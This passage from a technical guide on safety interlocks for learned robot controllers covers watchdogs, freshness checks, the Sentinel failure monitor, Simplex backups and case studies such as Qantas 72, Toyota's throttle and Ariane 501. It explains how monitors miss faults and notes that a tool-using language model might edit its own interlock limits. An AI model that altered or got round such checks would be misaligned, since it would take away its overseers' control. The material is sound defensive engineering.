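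Developers can also smooth the seams between chunks. Real-time chunking, by Black and colleagues, keeps the commands that the robot will carry out while the new chunk is being computed and generates the rest of that chunk to fit them. This reduced the largest step in *VioLA*'s standing-still recording from 0.332 to 0.064. Zhan and colleagues steer each new chunk toward the unused end of the old one, which cut jerk at the seams by 28 percent without reducing success. *ChunkFlow* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself to make overlapping chunks agree.

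The smoothest method can perform worst. In Zhan and colleagues' comparison, averaging the overlapping predictions gave the lowest jerk at the seams, 0.031, but also the lowest success rate, 82.7 percent. A detector based on jerk would have rated this method the best.

### False alarms in emergencies

A sudden change may be the right response. If a child steps in front of the small vehicle from the previous section, the model should jump to full braking. A CUSUM detector that uses the step-to-step difference as its signal records one flag, which fades while the brakes stay on. If the detector uses jerk instead, the same jump could raise the alarm.

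Balancing is harder to accommodate. After a shove, a humanoid may need several abrupt corrections within a fifth of a second, enough to raise an alarm with either signal. If the interlock then cuts motor power, it causes the fall that the corrections were meant to prevent. Adding shoves and emergency stops to the calibration data reduces such alarms, but it also loosens the threshold for detecting real faults.

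Even a signal that separates failures well can produce too many alarms. For the classifier with the AUROC of 0.972, Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of its scores in runs with an undisturbed camera. Warnings were active for only 2.63 percent of the steps in those runs, but they started an average of 3.32 times per run. An interlock that tripped on each warning would have interrupted the robot that often.

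### Qantas Flight 72

Ignoring brief disturbances prevents many false alarms, but it can let a repeated fault through. This happened on October 7, 2008, aboard Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The filter that failed screened a sensor input rather than a controller's output, and no learned model was involved. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, explains how the filter worked.

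The filter handled the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls, so the flight control computers push the nose down. The A330 had three units that supplied the angle. The computers averaged the values from units 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change. They did not use the median of all three because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft, where sideways airflow could cause the same error in both.

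The computers also compared the values with one another 25 times a second:

1. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers ignored both and used the last good result for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than 1 second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the current average for one sample, with no rate limit and no check against the median.

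A single short spike had no effect. But if a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first one began, and neither lasted a full second, the computers accepted the second spike as real.

Over the Indian Ocean, unit 1 began to send spikes marked as valid data. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees, but in ATSB's reconstruction, a spike of 50.6 degrees at the critical moment raised the average to 26 degrees. The computers responded to the apparent stall by pushing the nose down. The rate limiter then prolonged the error by slowing the false value's return to normal after the spike ended. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

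The movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. The ATSB counted at least 110 passengers and nine crew members injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

The filter's weakness came from a compromise between rejecting faulty data and responding to real maneuvers. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on a stored angle while maneuvering, so the computers had to accept a new value after that. Airbus had added this hold on the stored value after a test flight in December 1991 exposed a problem with an earlier version. In its safety assessment, Airbus considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them. Airbus knew that spikes occurred but expected very few on any one flight, and the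 unit manufacturer's analysis did not include a fault that produced them repeatedly. ATSB found no other case of this flaw pitching an aircraft down in more than 28 million flight hours. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus redesigned the filter so that bad data from any one unit cannot affect it.

A CUSUM detector has a similar weakness. With α = 0.05 and h = 2, a flag's effect on S disappears after 19 normal steps. Suppose the signal is the step-to-step difference, and the example actuator's model switches between −1 and +1 every 20 control periods, staying constant in between. Each switch causes one flag, so S rises to 0.95 and returns to 0 before the next switch. S never reaches h, so the detector raises no alarm even though the model outputs five full reversals a second. Larger jumps would not change this, because every flag adds the same amount to S. A second threshold, high enough that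 normal operation almost never reaches it, would catch large jumps like these, and the detector could count them over a minute or more instead of letting them fade.

Tests with a single injected fault would reveal neither weakness. A better test injects pairs and longer series of faults, and varies the time between faults to cover every time interval built into the code, including the hold time, the fade time and the length of a chunk.

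## Detecting late, frozen and stalled controllers

The checks so far examine commands that have arrived, so they do nothing if the model crashes and stops sending them. A motor driver that keeps acting on its last command will then hold the motor at the effort that command specified. The model can also freeze while another program keeps resending its last command, or it can keep producing new commands while the robot makes no progress. A timer can detect missing commands, and a sequence number or timestamp can detect old ones, but neither can detect a lack of progress.

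### The watchdog's timeout

The watchdog's countdown restarts whenever a valid command arrives. The example actuator expects a command every 10 milliseconds, so a timeout of 50 milliseconds trips after about five missing commands.

The machine keeps moving during the timeout. At 1 meter per second, it travels 5 centimeters in 50 milliseconds. If it then brakes at 2 meters per second squared, it stops after another 25 centimeters, for a total of 30. If the last command was to accelerate at 2 meters per second squared, the machine is moving at 1.1 meters per second when the watchdog trips, and the total rises to about 36 centimeters. With a timeout of half a second, it would travel at least 50 centimeters before it began to brake.

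A very short timeout causes false trips, because an ordinary operating system sometimes delays a program by tens of milliseconds. An engineer can record the gaps between commands in normal operation, set the timeout above the longest gap, and work out the stopping distance. If that distance is too long, the machine has to move more slowly or the commands have to arrive more regularly.

### What should reset the watchdog

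The code that resets a watchdog determines which failures it can detect. Many computers have a timer interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its current work at fixed intervals and run a short routine. Resetting the watchdog in that routine is convenient because the routine always runs on time, even when the control program has crashed or is stuck in an endless loop. The resets therefore show only that the processor and its timer still work.

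The control loop should reset the watchdog at the end of each cycle, after the model has produced a new output and that output has passed its checks. If several tasks have to run, each can set a flag when it finishes. A supervisor then resets the watchdog only if every flag is set, and clears the flags for the next cycle.

Even if the reset is in the right place, a watchdog can miss the fault when the program gets stuck in a small loop that contains the reset. A windowed watchdog also trips if a reset comes too early. For example, with a 10-millisecond loop and a window from 8 to 12 milliseconds, a program that skips most of its work and resets the watchdog after 1 millisecond will trip it.

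A question-and-answer watchdog is even harder to satisfy by accident. It sends the program a number, and the program must use it to calculate the right answer and reply in time. Each stage of the control loop can contribute one step of the calculation, so the answer is correct only if every stage ran in the right order. A correct answer shows that the code ran, but the model may still have calculated a useless command.

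### Sequence numbers and timestamps

Suppose the model freezes, but a separate program keeps sending the model's last output to the motor driver every 10 milliseconds. The watchdog never trips because commands still arrive on time. If the repeated command is a target position, the joint holds still, but if it is a speed, the machine keeps moving.

The interlock can tell whether a command is new by checking a sequence number sent with it. The model's program adds 1 to the number after each new output, and the interlock resets the watchdog only if the number has advanced. If the program that forwards the commands did the counting instead, it would number repeated copies as if they were new. Checking whether the command's value has changed is not reliable, because a controller holding a robot still may correctly send the same command hundreds of times.

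An 8-bit sequence number returns to 0 after 255, so at 100 commands a second it repeats every 2.56 seconds. The interlock therefore has to subtract the old number from the new one modulo 256. A result of 0 means the command is a repeat, 1 to 127 means it is newer, and 128 to 255 means it arrived out of order.

Sequence numbers show the order of commands but not their age. If a network connection develops a backlog, every command may arrive in order and without repeats, but half a second late. A timestamp lets the interlock measure the delay and reject commands older than a set limit.

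The most useful timestamp is the time of the sensor reading on which the command was based. If a camera freezes and keeps supplying the same picture, the model still calculates new outputs, and their sequence numbers advance normally. Only the picture's original timestamp shows that the robot is acting on an old picture.

Comparing timestamps from two computers gives the wrong age if their clocks differ. A 30-millisecond difference turns a 50-millisecond age limit into 20 or 80 milliseconds, depending on which clock is ahead. To avoid this, the motor computer can attach its own clock reading to the sensor data, and the model's computer can copy that reading into the command, so that one clock measures the whole round trip. The interlock should also reject negative ages, since a timestamp from the future would pass a test that only checks whether the age is below the limit.

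Models that output chunks need a longer limit. In a chunk of ten commands sent 10 milliseconds apart, the last one relies on a picture at least 90 milliseconds old, even when everything is working. If the model stops running, the program that plays the chunk can still send the remaining commands on time. It should stop when they run out, and a separate watchdog should check that new chunks keep arriving.

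### The Toyota throttle investigations

A dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle shows how much can depend on the watchdog's design. A computer reads the accelerator pedal and a motor opens the throttle, which controls the engine's power. After drivers reported that their cars had accelerated on their own, the US government asked NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes the software study, which ran from April to August 2010 and focused on the 2005 Camry.

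NASA found no timing problem that could start an unintended acceleration. If the processor fell too far behind, its queue of waiting events would fill up, and the operating system would then let the watchdog reset the computer. NASA expected an endless loop to cause a reset too. Every function the team managed to time took less than a tenth of the time available, even in its longest possible run. But the timing tool could not handle several tasks running at once, and the team did not test enough to establish how the car behaves during a reset. According to the US Department of Transportation, NASA found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations.

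Toyota had used the watchdog as evidence that its software was sound. One concern was stack overflow, in which a program runs out of memory for its unfinished function calls and overwrites other data. Toyota argued that an overflow would probably cause misbehavior that led to a watchdog reset, and that no reset had occurred in testing. This argument holds only if the watchdog would have detected the damage.

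Michael Barr, a software engineer, testified that the watchdog in Toyota's Camry often would not detect that a task had died (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). He was the plaintiffs' expert in a lawsuit that Jean Bookout and the estate of Barbara Schwarz brought against Toyota over a crash, and his team had studied Toyota's code for about 18 months. The Camry's software had 24 tasks, all of which were supposed to keep running. According to Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, a timer interrupt reset the watchdog, so it could never detect the death of most of these tasks, and it also allowed processor overloads of up to 1.5 seconds. A car at 68 miles per hour travels about 46 meters in that time.

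Barr's slides list what happened when each of the 24 tasks died. The watchdog reset the computer for only one of them. Eight other deaths could stall the engine or cut its power in other ways, some only after the driver moved a pedal. The remaining 15 went undetected in at least one vehicle test.

The most serious case was "Task X", which calculated how far to open the throttle. If it stopped running, a separate motor control task kept using the last value in memory, which is the stale-command fault described above. In one test with a set speed of 68 miles per hour, the car accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. Task X also contained the software's own fail-safes, so they stopped too. Task X normally updated the throttle value every 8 milliseconds, so a sequence number stored beside the value would have exposed the fault almost at once.

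A second chip could cut the engine's power, but only if the driver's use of the brake changed after Task X died. A driver who was already braking had to lift their foot completely off the brake pedal first. Toyota's expert called this a designed fail-safe. Barr objected that a real one would not require the driver to do something so counterintuitive in an emergency.

NASA mostly examined faults that overwhelm or hang the processor, while Barr focused on a single task dying while the others kept running. Barr's tests are strong evidence that the watchdog could miss a dead task, but they do not show that a task ever died in a customer's car. Barr thought the undetected death of Task X was the most likely explanation for the crash but could not identify the defect with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence.

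NASA and Barr disagree about overload. NASA expected it to cause a reset, but Barr said the watchdog could not reliably detect it. They also had different figures for maximum stack use. Toyota's analysis put it at 1,688 of 4,096 bytes, or 41 percent. Barr calculated 94 percent and said that Toyota had left out about 350 functions and the operating system's use of the stack.

### Measuring progress

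A controller can pass every test of timing and freshness while the robot pushes against a closed door. The simplest check for this compares the robot's measured position with its position a fixed time earlier:

displacement = norm of (position now − position T seconds ago)

The check reports a stall if the displacement stays below a threshold, which for a robot arm might be 5 millimeters over 2 seconds. Nav2, a navigation package for ROS 2, has a similar check that by default requires a robot to move at least half a meter every 10 seconds.

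The stall check should use measured positions because the commands may change even when the robot is stuck. A hand that shakes back and forth by a centimeter moves a long way in total but has almost no displacement over 2 seconds, so a check with a 2-second window correctly reports a stall. The length of the window matters because the same check would wrongly report a stall for a hand that polishes a surface in 2-second circles, which ends each window where it began.

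Holding still is often correct, as when a robot is waiting for a person to move away, holding two parts together while glue sets, or has finished its task. Comparing motion with motor effort resolves some of these cases. If the motors are pushing hard and nothing moves, the robot is probably blocked, although an arm holding up a heavy load looks the same. If the motors are idle, the robot may be waiting or the model may have stalled, and position data cannot distinguish the two. The robot's program can pause the displacement check during planned waits, and a time limit on the whole task catches stalls that the check misses.

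Gupta tested several signals for predicting failure, including stall detection, defined as consecutive steps with a displacement below a threshold. Its AUROC was 0.49 for VQ-BeT, 0.50 for Diffusion Policy and 0.53 for ACT, all close to chance. But the object-pushing task was a poor test of this signal because, as Gupta notes, it may not produce stalls. VQ-BeT had only one stalled step in total, and Diffusion Policy had 117 across 200 episodes. If nearly every episode has a stall score of zero, the AUROC must be close to 0.5, even if the signal might be useful on other tasks.

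### Sentinel's consistency test

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), Agia, Sinha and colleagues tested the Sentinel monitor on Diffusion Policy models. Sentinel's consistency check is a statistical test of whether the model keeps changing its plans. Its progress check uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to assess from video whether the robot is making progress on its task. Sentinel raises an alarm if either check reports a failure.

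The models predict chunks of 16 commands, and the robot carries out only the first 4 or 8 of each, so consecutive chunks overlap. Comparing one old plan with one new plan is unreliable, since a working model may switch between two equally good routes. Sentinel instead draws many plans from the model each time, 32 or 256 depending on the task, and compares the two sets. One of its measures is

distance = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

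where the similarity of two plans x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖² / β), and β sets how quickly similarity falls as plans move apart. Identical plans have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0.

For the robot that can go over or under an obstacle, if half the plans in each set go over and half go under, all three averages are about 0.5, and the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The model still produces both kinds of plan, but its behavior is consistent. If every old plan goes over and every new one goes under, the distance is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

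Sentinel adds up these distances during a run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the final totals in successful runs. Because the total never falls, widely spaced faults do not fade from it as they do from a CUSUM score. For the same reason, a run much longer than the calibration runs can trigger an alarm even if each distance is normal.

Agia and colleagues use conformal calibration to prove a limit on false alarms. This limit applies only to the statistical test, and only to runs that resemble the calibration runs. They calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task but 10 for the real robot, fewer than the 19 needed for a 95 percent guarantee.

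Sentinel's test, which compares whole sets of plans, raised far fewer false alarms than a simpler test that measured how far the old plan was from the nearest new one. In a simulated task where two robot arms closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the simpler test raised false alarms in 73 percent of successful runs, compared with 7 percent for Sentinel's. The performance of Sentinel's test depends on how often the model predicts. On the object-pushing task, it detected 95 percent of failures when the robot carried out 8 commands between predictions, but only 61 percent when it carried out 2, because too little changed between predictions.

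### Sentinel's video judge

The consistency test cannot detect a model that confidently does the wrong thing or keeps producing the same output. For these failures, Sentinel sends a vision-language model a video at about one frame per second, with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. Sentinel prompts it to write questions about the video, answer them, assess the robot's progress and finish with "ok" or "failure". In the experiments, Sentinel ran this check twice per run.

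The table shows the share of failures each part detected. In the blanket task, two simulated arms had to cover an object with a blanket but tended to let go too early. In the chair task, a real robot pushed a chair under a table.

| Task and main type of failure | Consistency test | Video judge | Both | False alarms with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box, erratic | 99% | 77% | 100% | 13% |
| Box, no progress | 65% | 88% | 96% | 14% |
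| Blanket, no progress | 12% | 85% | 88% | 11% |
| Chair, real robot | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

The blanket task is the best evidence for a separate progress check, since the consistency test missed nearly all of the failures on that task. The chair result is encouraging but comes from only ten failed and ten successful runs. Although all ten failures were detected, the true detection rate could still be about 70 percent.

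The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the model and the scene. GPT-4o was the best judge of the box task but wrongly reported failure in 95 percent of the successful blanket runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the blanket task, where the team took a majority vote over three versions of the prompt. Given only a single image of the box task, GPT-4o classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones, because it could not identify the closed lids without a view of them open.

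The judge was also slow. On average, it detected box failures about 21 seconds into a 24-second task and blanket failures 12 seconds into a 13-second task, and GPT-4o took another 14 seconds to reply. Agia and colleagues argue that a lack of progress rarely needs an urgent response. That is reasonable for a misplaced blanket, but a robot pressing on something fragile or on a person needs a force limit that acts much sooner.

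Agia's 2026 thesis repeats Sentinel's 2024 design and results, so the figures still describe vision-language models that are now several generations old. They are a poor guide to the accuracy or speed of current models. Some newer robots pair a slow model that plans with a fast one that controls the motors, and Agia proposes that the slow model could also detect failures. This would replace the separate judge, but a planner that has misinterpreted the task may also misjudge whether the robot is making progress.

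## The order of the checks, the response to a trip and independence from the model

All the checks fit into one short program. This version serves the example actuator, or several motors with the same limits.

```
Every 10 ms:
  if tripped: carry out the safe-state response and stop here
  u = newest message from the model
  if u is a repeat, or its sensor data is over 50 ms old:  MISS
  if u does not hold exactly one number per motor:         MISS
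  if any number in u is NaN or infinite:                   MISS
  if any number in u is beyond ±2:                         MISS
  target  = u, each number clamped to ±1
  command = last + (target − last, each change clamped to ±0.02)
  update the shift score from u; if it passes its limit:   TRIP
  send command; last = command; misses = 0

MISS: misses = misses + 1
      if misses ≥ 5: TRIP; otherwise send last again
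```

### Why the checks run in this order

The freshness test comes first because the contents of an old message don't matter. It also keeps repeated messages from reaching the later shift detector, where they would register as a run of zero changes and lower the detector's score while the model was frozen.

The shape test has to come before any test of individual numbers. If a message for a 29-joint robot loses its first number, every joint receives its neighbor's command, and all those values may be finite and within range. If the message contains only one number, some Python libraries copy it to all 29 joints without raising an error.

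The finiteness test protects the later arithmetic, especially the stored value `last`, which a NaN would permanently corrupt. The range clamp comes before the rate limit so that each step moves toward an allowed target. The shift detector can come late, as long as it reads the raw output `u`. The program updates `last` only at the end, once the motor command is final.

If the last command was 0.30 and any of three faulty messages arrives, the motor receives 0.30 again. If the fault continues, the interlock trips on the fifth miss, 50 milliseconds after the last good command.

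| Message | Test that stops it | What could happen without that test |
|---|---|---|
| NaN | Finiteness | `last` becomes NaN, and so does every later command |
| 40 | The ±2 limit | If the model is stuck at 40, the motor reaches full effort in 0.35 seconds |
| 0.31, computed from sensor data 80 ms old | Freshness | At 1 meter per second, the machine is 8 centimeters from where the model places it |

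The program needs a limit for absurd values as well as a clamp. Without that limit, the clamp would turn an output of 40 into 1, and the rate limit would then raise the command by 0.02 per period. A shift detector that uses step-to-step differences would not detect a repeated output of 40, because the difference would be zero.

One good message clears the program's count of misses, so a model that sends four bad messages for every good one never causes a trip. Instead of clearing the count, the program can subtract 0.1 after each good message, stopping at zero. From the fourth message on, the count is then 4, 3.9, 4.9 and 5.9, and the interlock trips on the seventh message. The program can also hang, so the motor driver needs its own watchdog.

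### No trip response is always safe

When the interlock trips, it blocks the model's commands and must either send the motors a different command or cut their power. The table compares five responses for a car whose model commands the steering torque, an arm whose model commands joint torques, and a drone whose model commands each rotor's thrust.

| Response | Car with a driver | Arm holding a load | Drone in flight |
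|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | Keeps turning after the bend ends | Holds the load if the arm was still, but may swing it if the arm was moving | Tips over, because staying level takes constant corrections |
| Send zero | The driver steers alone | Drops the load | Falls |
| Ramp down to zero | The driver has a moment to take over | The load sinks onto whatever is below | Falls slightly later |
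| Cut power | The driver may lose power steering too | Brakes hold the arm, if it has them | Falls |
| Hand over to a backup controller | Works if the backup can follow the road | Holds the load in place | Levels off and lands |

A drone that loses thrust at a height of 20 meters hits the ground two seconds later at about 20 meters per second. Sending zero is reasonable for the car only because the driver is the backup controller. If the driver takes two seconds to respond, a car moving at 30 meters per second travels 60 meters with nobody steering.

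The right response to a trip depends on what the commands control. If a robot arm's commands are joint speeds, zero means "hold still" and is probably the best response. If they are joint angles, zero moves the arm to a particular pose, and it could hit a person on the way.

As with the drone, cutting power to a walking robot can be dangerous. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that a stationary arm is typically safe once its power is cut, but a walking humanoid falls, which may be worse than the hazard that prompted the stop. ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance.

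Software can also try several responses in turn. In DAM, each response has a fallback. If holding position fails, the robot returns to its home position, and if that fails, it makes an emergency stop. Handing control to a person has a time limit, after which the robot returns home. Every sequence of fallbacks ends in the emergency stop, which suits an arm bolted to a table, but a drone would have to land instead.

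A trip also takes time to work. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) let a language model write and start programs for a machine that coats glass with layers of metal and carbon. When the model called the abort function, the call returned at once, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds, and a dialog box waiting for an operator could delay it further. Penkov and colleagues therefore recommend checking the machine's state with a second call after every command.

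### Simplex: a backup controller and a switching rule

A backup controller helps only if it takes over while it can still keep the machine safe. The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and others, is a standard way to arrange this. It combines a complex controller that nobody can verify, a simple one that engineers trust, and a rule for switching between them.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They give the fast program a time limit and let it reorder the items in a list but not change them. A quick pass then checks whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if time has run out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

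A command to a machine may have no such test of correctness, so Simplex tests the state to which the command would lead. If the backup could still stabilize the machine from there, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and new, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

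*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, calls the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe the backup's recoverable region. For a rover whose backup brakes, this region contains every state in which the braking distance, v²/(2a), is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. A rover moving at 1 meter per second and braking at 2 meters per second squared stops in 0.25 meters. If it is 0.32 meters from a wall and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, braking now would work. By the next check, at the same speed, only 0.22 meters would remain, which is less than the rover needs to stop. The monitor has to switch to the backup now, so its rule must always look at least one check period ahead.

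Returning control to the model is a separate decision. In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently. Phan and colleagues describe two ways to return control without constant switching. The monitor can simulate the model for some time ahead and return control only if no new switch to the backup would follow, or it can wait until the machine is well inside the recoverable region.

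They also found that a network trained with a backup can come to depend on it. They used two algorithms to train networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, the backup replaced every unrecoverable action, and the network learned only from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the action it had proposed. They then tested each network from 1,000 starting positions, ending a run at the first unrecoverable action. With both algorithms, the networks trained on replacements failed in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average, while the penalized networks never failed. A model that trains behind an interlock therefore needs to learn from its rejected commands, or it may rely on the interlock constantly.

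### Simplex on a pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two working systems, each built on a single chip divided into two virtual machines, which are separate software environments with their own memory and operating system. One virtual machine ran the neural network, while the other ran the monitor and the safe controller and was the only one that could command the motors.

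The first system balanced a pendulum on the end of a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and two speeds, and the monitor computes a single number from them:

instability index = xᵀPx

P is a fixed 4 × 4 matrix, chosen so that the safe controller can recover from any state with an index below 1. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. It switched to the safe controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1. In the recorded test, a push sent the pendulum toward instability while the network was in control. The safe controller brought the pendulum back, and the network then resumed control.

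The slowest of 10,000 round trips between the monitor's side and the network took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the control period of 4 milliseconds. The monitor also checked whether the network's output was fresh, so a late output could trigger a switch. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting the next state, which their monitor did not do. They judged this acceptable because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never appeared in their experiments.

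The second system was a wheeled rover in a corridor. Its monitor used a laser scanner to measure the distance to obstacles, and capped the speed at 1.5 meters per second in an outer zone and 1 meter per second in a nearer one. In the nearest zone, it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond period. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, the monitor cut its speed near the walls, and it reached the end of the course without a collision. Nesti and colleagues report no failure rates over repeated runs, so these tests demonstrate the monitor but don't measure its reliability.

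A cautious estimate of the recoverable region makes the monitor switch away from the better controller too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem for a robot that must stay within 1 meter of a path. For each range of bends, the method calculates in advance the states from which each backup can recover. While the robot drives, the monitor considers only the bends ahead, and it allows a command if at least one backup could recover from the resulting state. If none could, the robot switches to the backup that passed this check for the previous command. That backup can still recover because the robot is now in the state for which the monitor checked it.

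This reasoning is strictly valid only if the prediction is exact. Predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the monitor. A more realistic simulation required looking further ahead. Jäger and colleagues worked out how much further, and tests on the real robot gave a similar figure. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

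### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded on June 4, 1996, after its guidance software detected an error and responded as specified. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) describes the sequence of events.

The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measure its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a standby with identical hardware and software. Both ran an alignment calculation that was needed only before launch. The designers had let it keep running for about the first 40 seconds of flight because this helped restart interrupted countdowns on Ariane 4.

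About 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, the calculation converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The number was too large to fit because it depended on horizontal speed, which built up five times as fast as on Ariane 4. The developers had identified seven variables at risk of this error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it could never grow that large, and they were also trying to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent.

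The specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The standby shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, air pressure tore it apart, and it self-destructed.

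The Inquiry Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". Shutting down a processor makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the standby is unlikely to have the same fault. The specification was written only for faults of that kind. A design error is present in every copy of the software, so the same response shut down two units whose hardware was working. Two identical interlocks would also share any design error.

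The Board recommended that no sensor ever stop sending its best estimate. This is consistent with the rule of blocking a command that contains NaN, because a motor on a workbench can stop, whereas a rocket in flight has no safe state without guidance. In the rocket's case, ignoring the failed calculation would have done no harm.

The fault report must also be impossible to mistake for data. If an interlock signals a fault by sending −999 in place of a command, a motor driver that clamps its input to ±1 will convert it to −1, which is full reverse. A separate status field that the driver checks before reading any numbers avoids this. A range clamp on the nozzles would not have saved Ariane 501, because their extreme positions were within their range.

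### Latching and reset margins

If an interlock trips at 348 kelvins and releases as soon as the reading is lower, a reading that wavers around 348 will switch the machine on and off repeatedly. A reset margin prevents this by putting the release point some way below the trip point. A latched interlock also needs a reset request before it releases.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, use both in a simulated chemical plant, where language models act as operators and try to recover from faults. Eleven interlocks protect the plant, including these:

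| Interlock | Trips at | Can reset below | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 348 K | 345 K | Stop heating, start emergency cooling |
| Reactor pressure, stage 1 | 4.00 bar | 3.80 bar | Stop heating, open the vents fully |
| Reactor pressure, stage 2 | 4.35 bar | 4.13 bar | The same, and limit the feed to 40 percent and stop the plant |

All eleven latch, and six of them, including stage 2 of the pressure protection, also latch a plant-wide stop. The values are for the simulation and are not recommendations for a real plant.

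The first of the two pressure stages leaves the feed running because the reaction and the incoming liquid both absorb heat. Cutting the feed at the first sign of high pressure would reduce that cooling.

An interlock's command may also fail. One of the plant's simulated faults limits the hydrogen vent to 20 percent of its opening, so the pressure will not fall as it should even when the interlock correctly orders the vent fully open. A second sensor on the valve would show whether it had moved.

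Whether a person should have to do the reset depends on what caused the trip. The pendulum's monitor returned control automatically, which is reasonable after a push. If the model is faulty, an automatic reset leads to another trip. A program can allow, say, three automatic resets an hour and require a person after that. It should also store the latch and the cause of the trip in permanent memory, because restarting the computer would otherwise clear both.

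### Independence from the model

An interlock is independent if no failure of the model can disable it, give it false information or bypass it. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. In practice, independence depends on how the model and the interlock share a processor, power, sensors, wiring and settings.

A model running on a powerful graphics chip can draw enough current to make the voltage of a shared power supply dip and restart the interlock's processor. Giving the interlock its own supply prevents this. Engineers can also wire a relay so that the motors, or their brakes, have power only while the interlock holds the relay closed. Losing the interlock then has the same effect as a trip, which suits a machine that can safely lose power.

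OperAItor shows the value of separate sensors. In one fault, the controller's pressure reading is 1.2 bar too low. The controller regulates this reading to 3.0 bar, so the true pressure rises toward 4.2 bar. The interlock uses the true pressure and trips at 4.00 bar. If it used the controller's reading, it would not trip until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar. A real interlock can't access the true value, so it needs its own sensor, which can also fail. The rover's monitor was less independent because it used the same laser scanner as the network.

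No command should be able to reach the motors without passing through the checks. On the rover, the motor connection belonged to the monitor's virtual machine, so the network could not use it. Penkov and colleagues' coating machine enforces its interlocks on the path shared by commands from the model and from the operators' control panels, so an interlock that blocks a button on the panel also blocks the same command from the model.

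The model must not be able to change the limits. A network that only outputs torques cannot edit a file, but a language model with access to software tools might, and so might an attacker who has taken over the model's computer. The language models in OperAItor cannot change a trip threshold or override an active interlock. In Penkov and colleagues' experiment, the model also had no write access to the measurements that determined its score, but nobody has deliberately tried to break that system's protections. DAM lets users change its limits over a network while the robot is running. This is convenient for engineers, but the model's software should not have access to that connection.

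### Where to run the checks

The place where the checks run determines which failures they survive.

| Location | Model's program crashes | Model's operating system freezes | Model's computer loses power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same program as the model | Checks stop | Checks stop | Checks stop |
| Separate virtual machine | Checks run | Checks run | Checks stop |
| Microcontroller with its own supply | Checks run | Checks run | Checks run |
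| FPGA with its own supply | Checks run | Checks run | Checks run |

Safety checks are easiest to write and change when they run in the same program as the model. DAM runs most of its checks in Python but puts its watchdog and emergency stop in separate code written in Rust. A busy or stuck Python program therefore cannot delay a stop, although a computer failure still can.

A microcontroller is a small, cheap computer that can run a single short program without a full operating system. openpilot uses one to enforce its limits. An FPGA is a chip with configurable logic circuits, so a check can run as a circuit instead of a list of instructions. Sha suggests putting the trusted backup controller in an FPGA to make it immune to operating system faults, but circuits are harder to design, test and change than a few lines of code.

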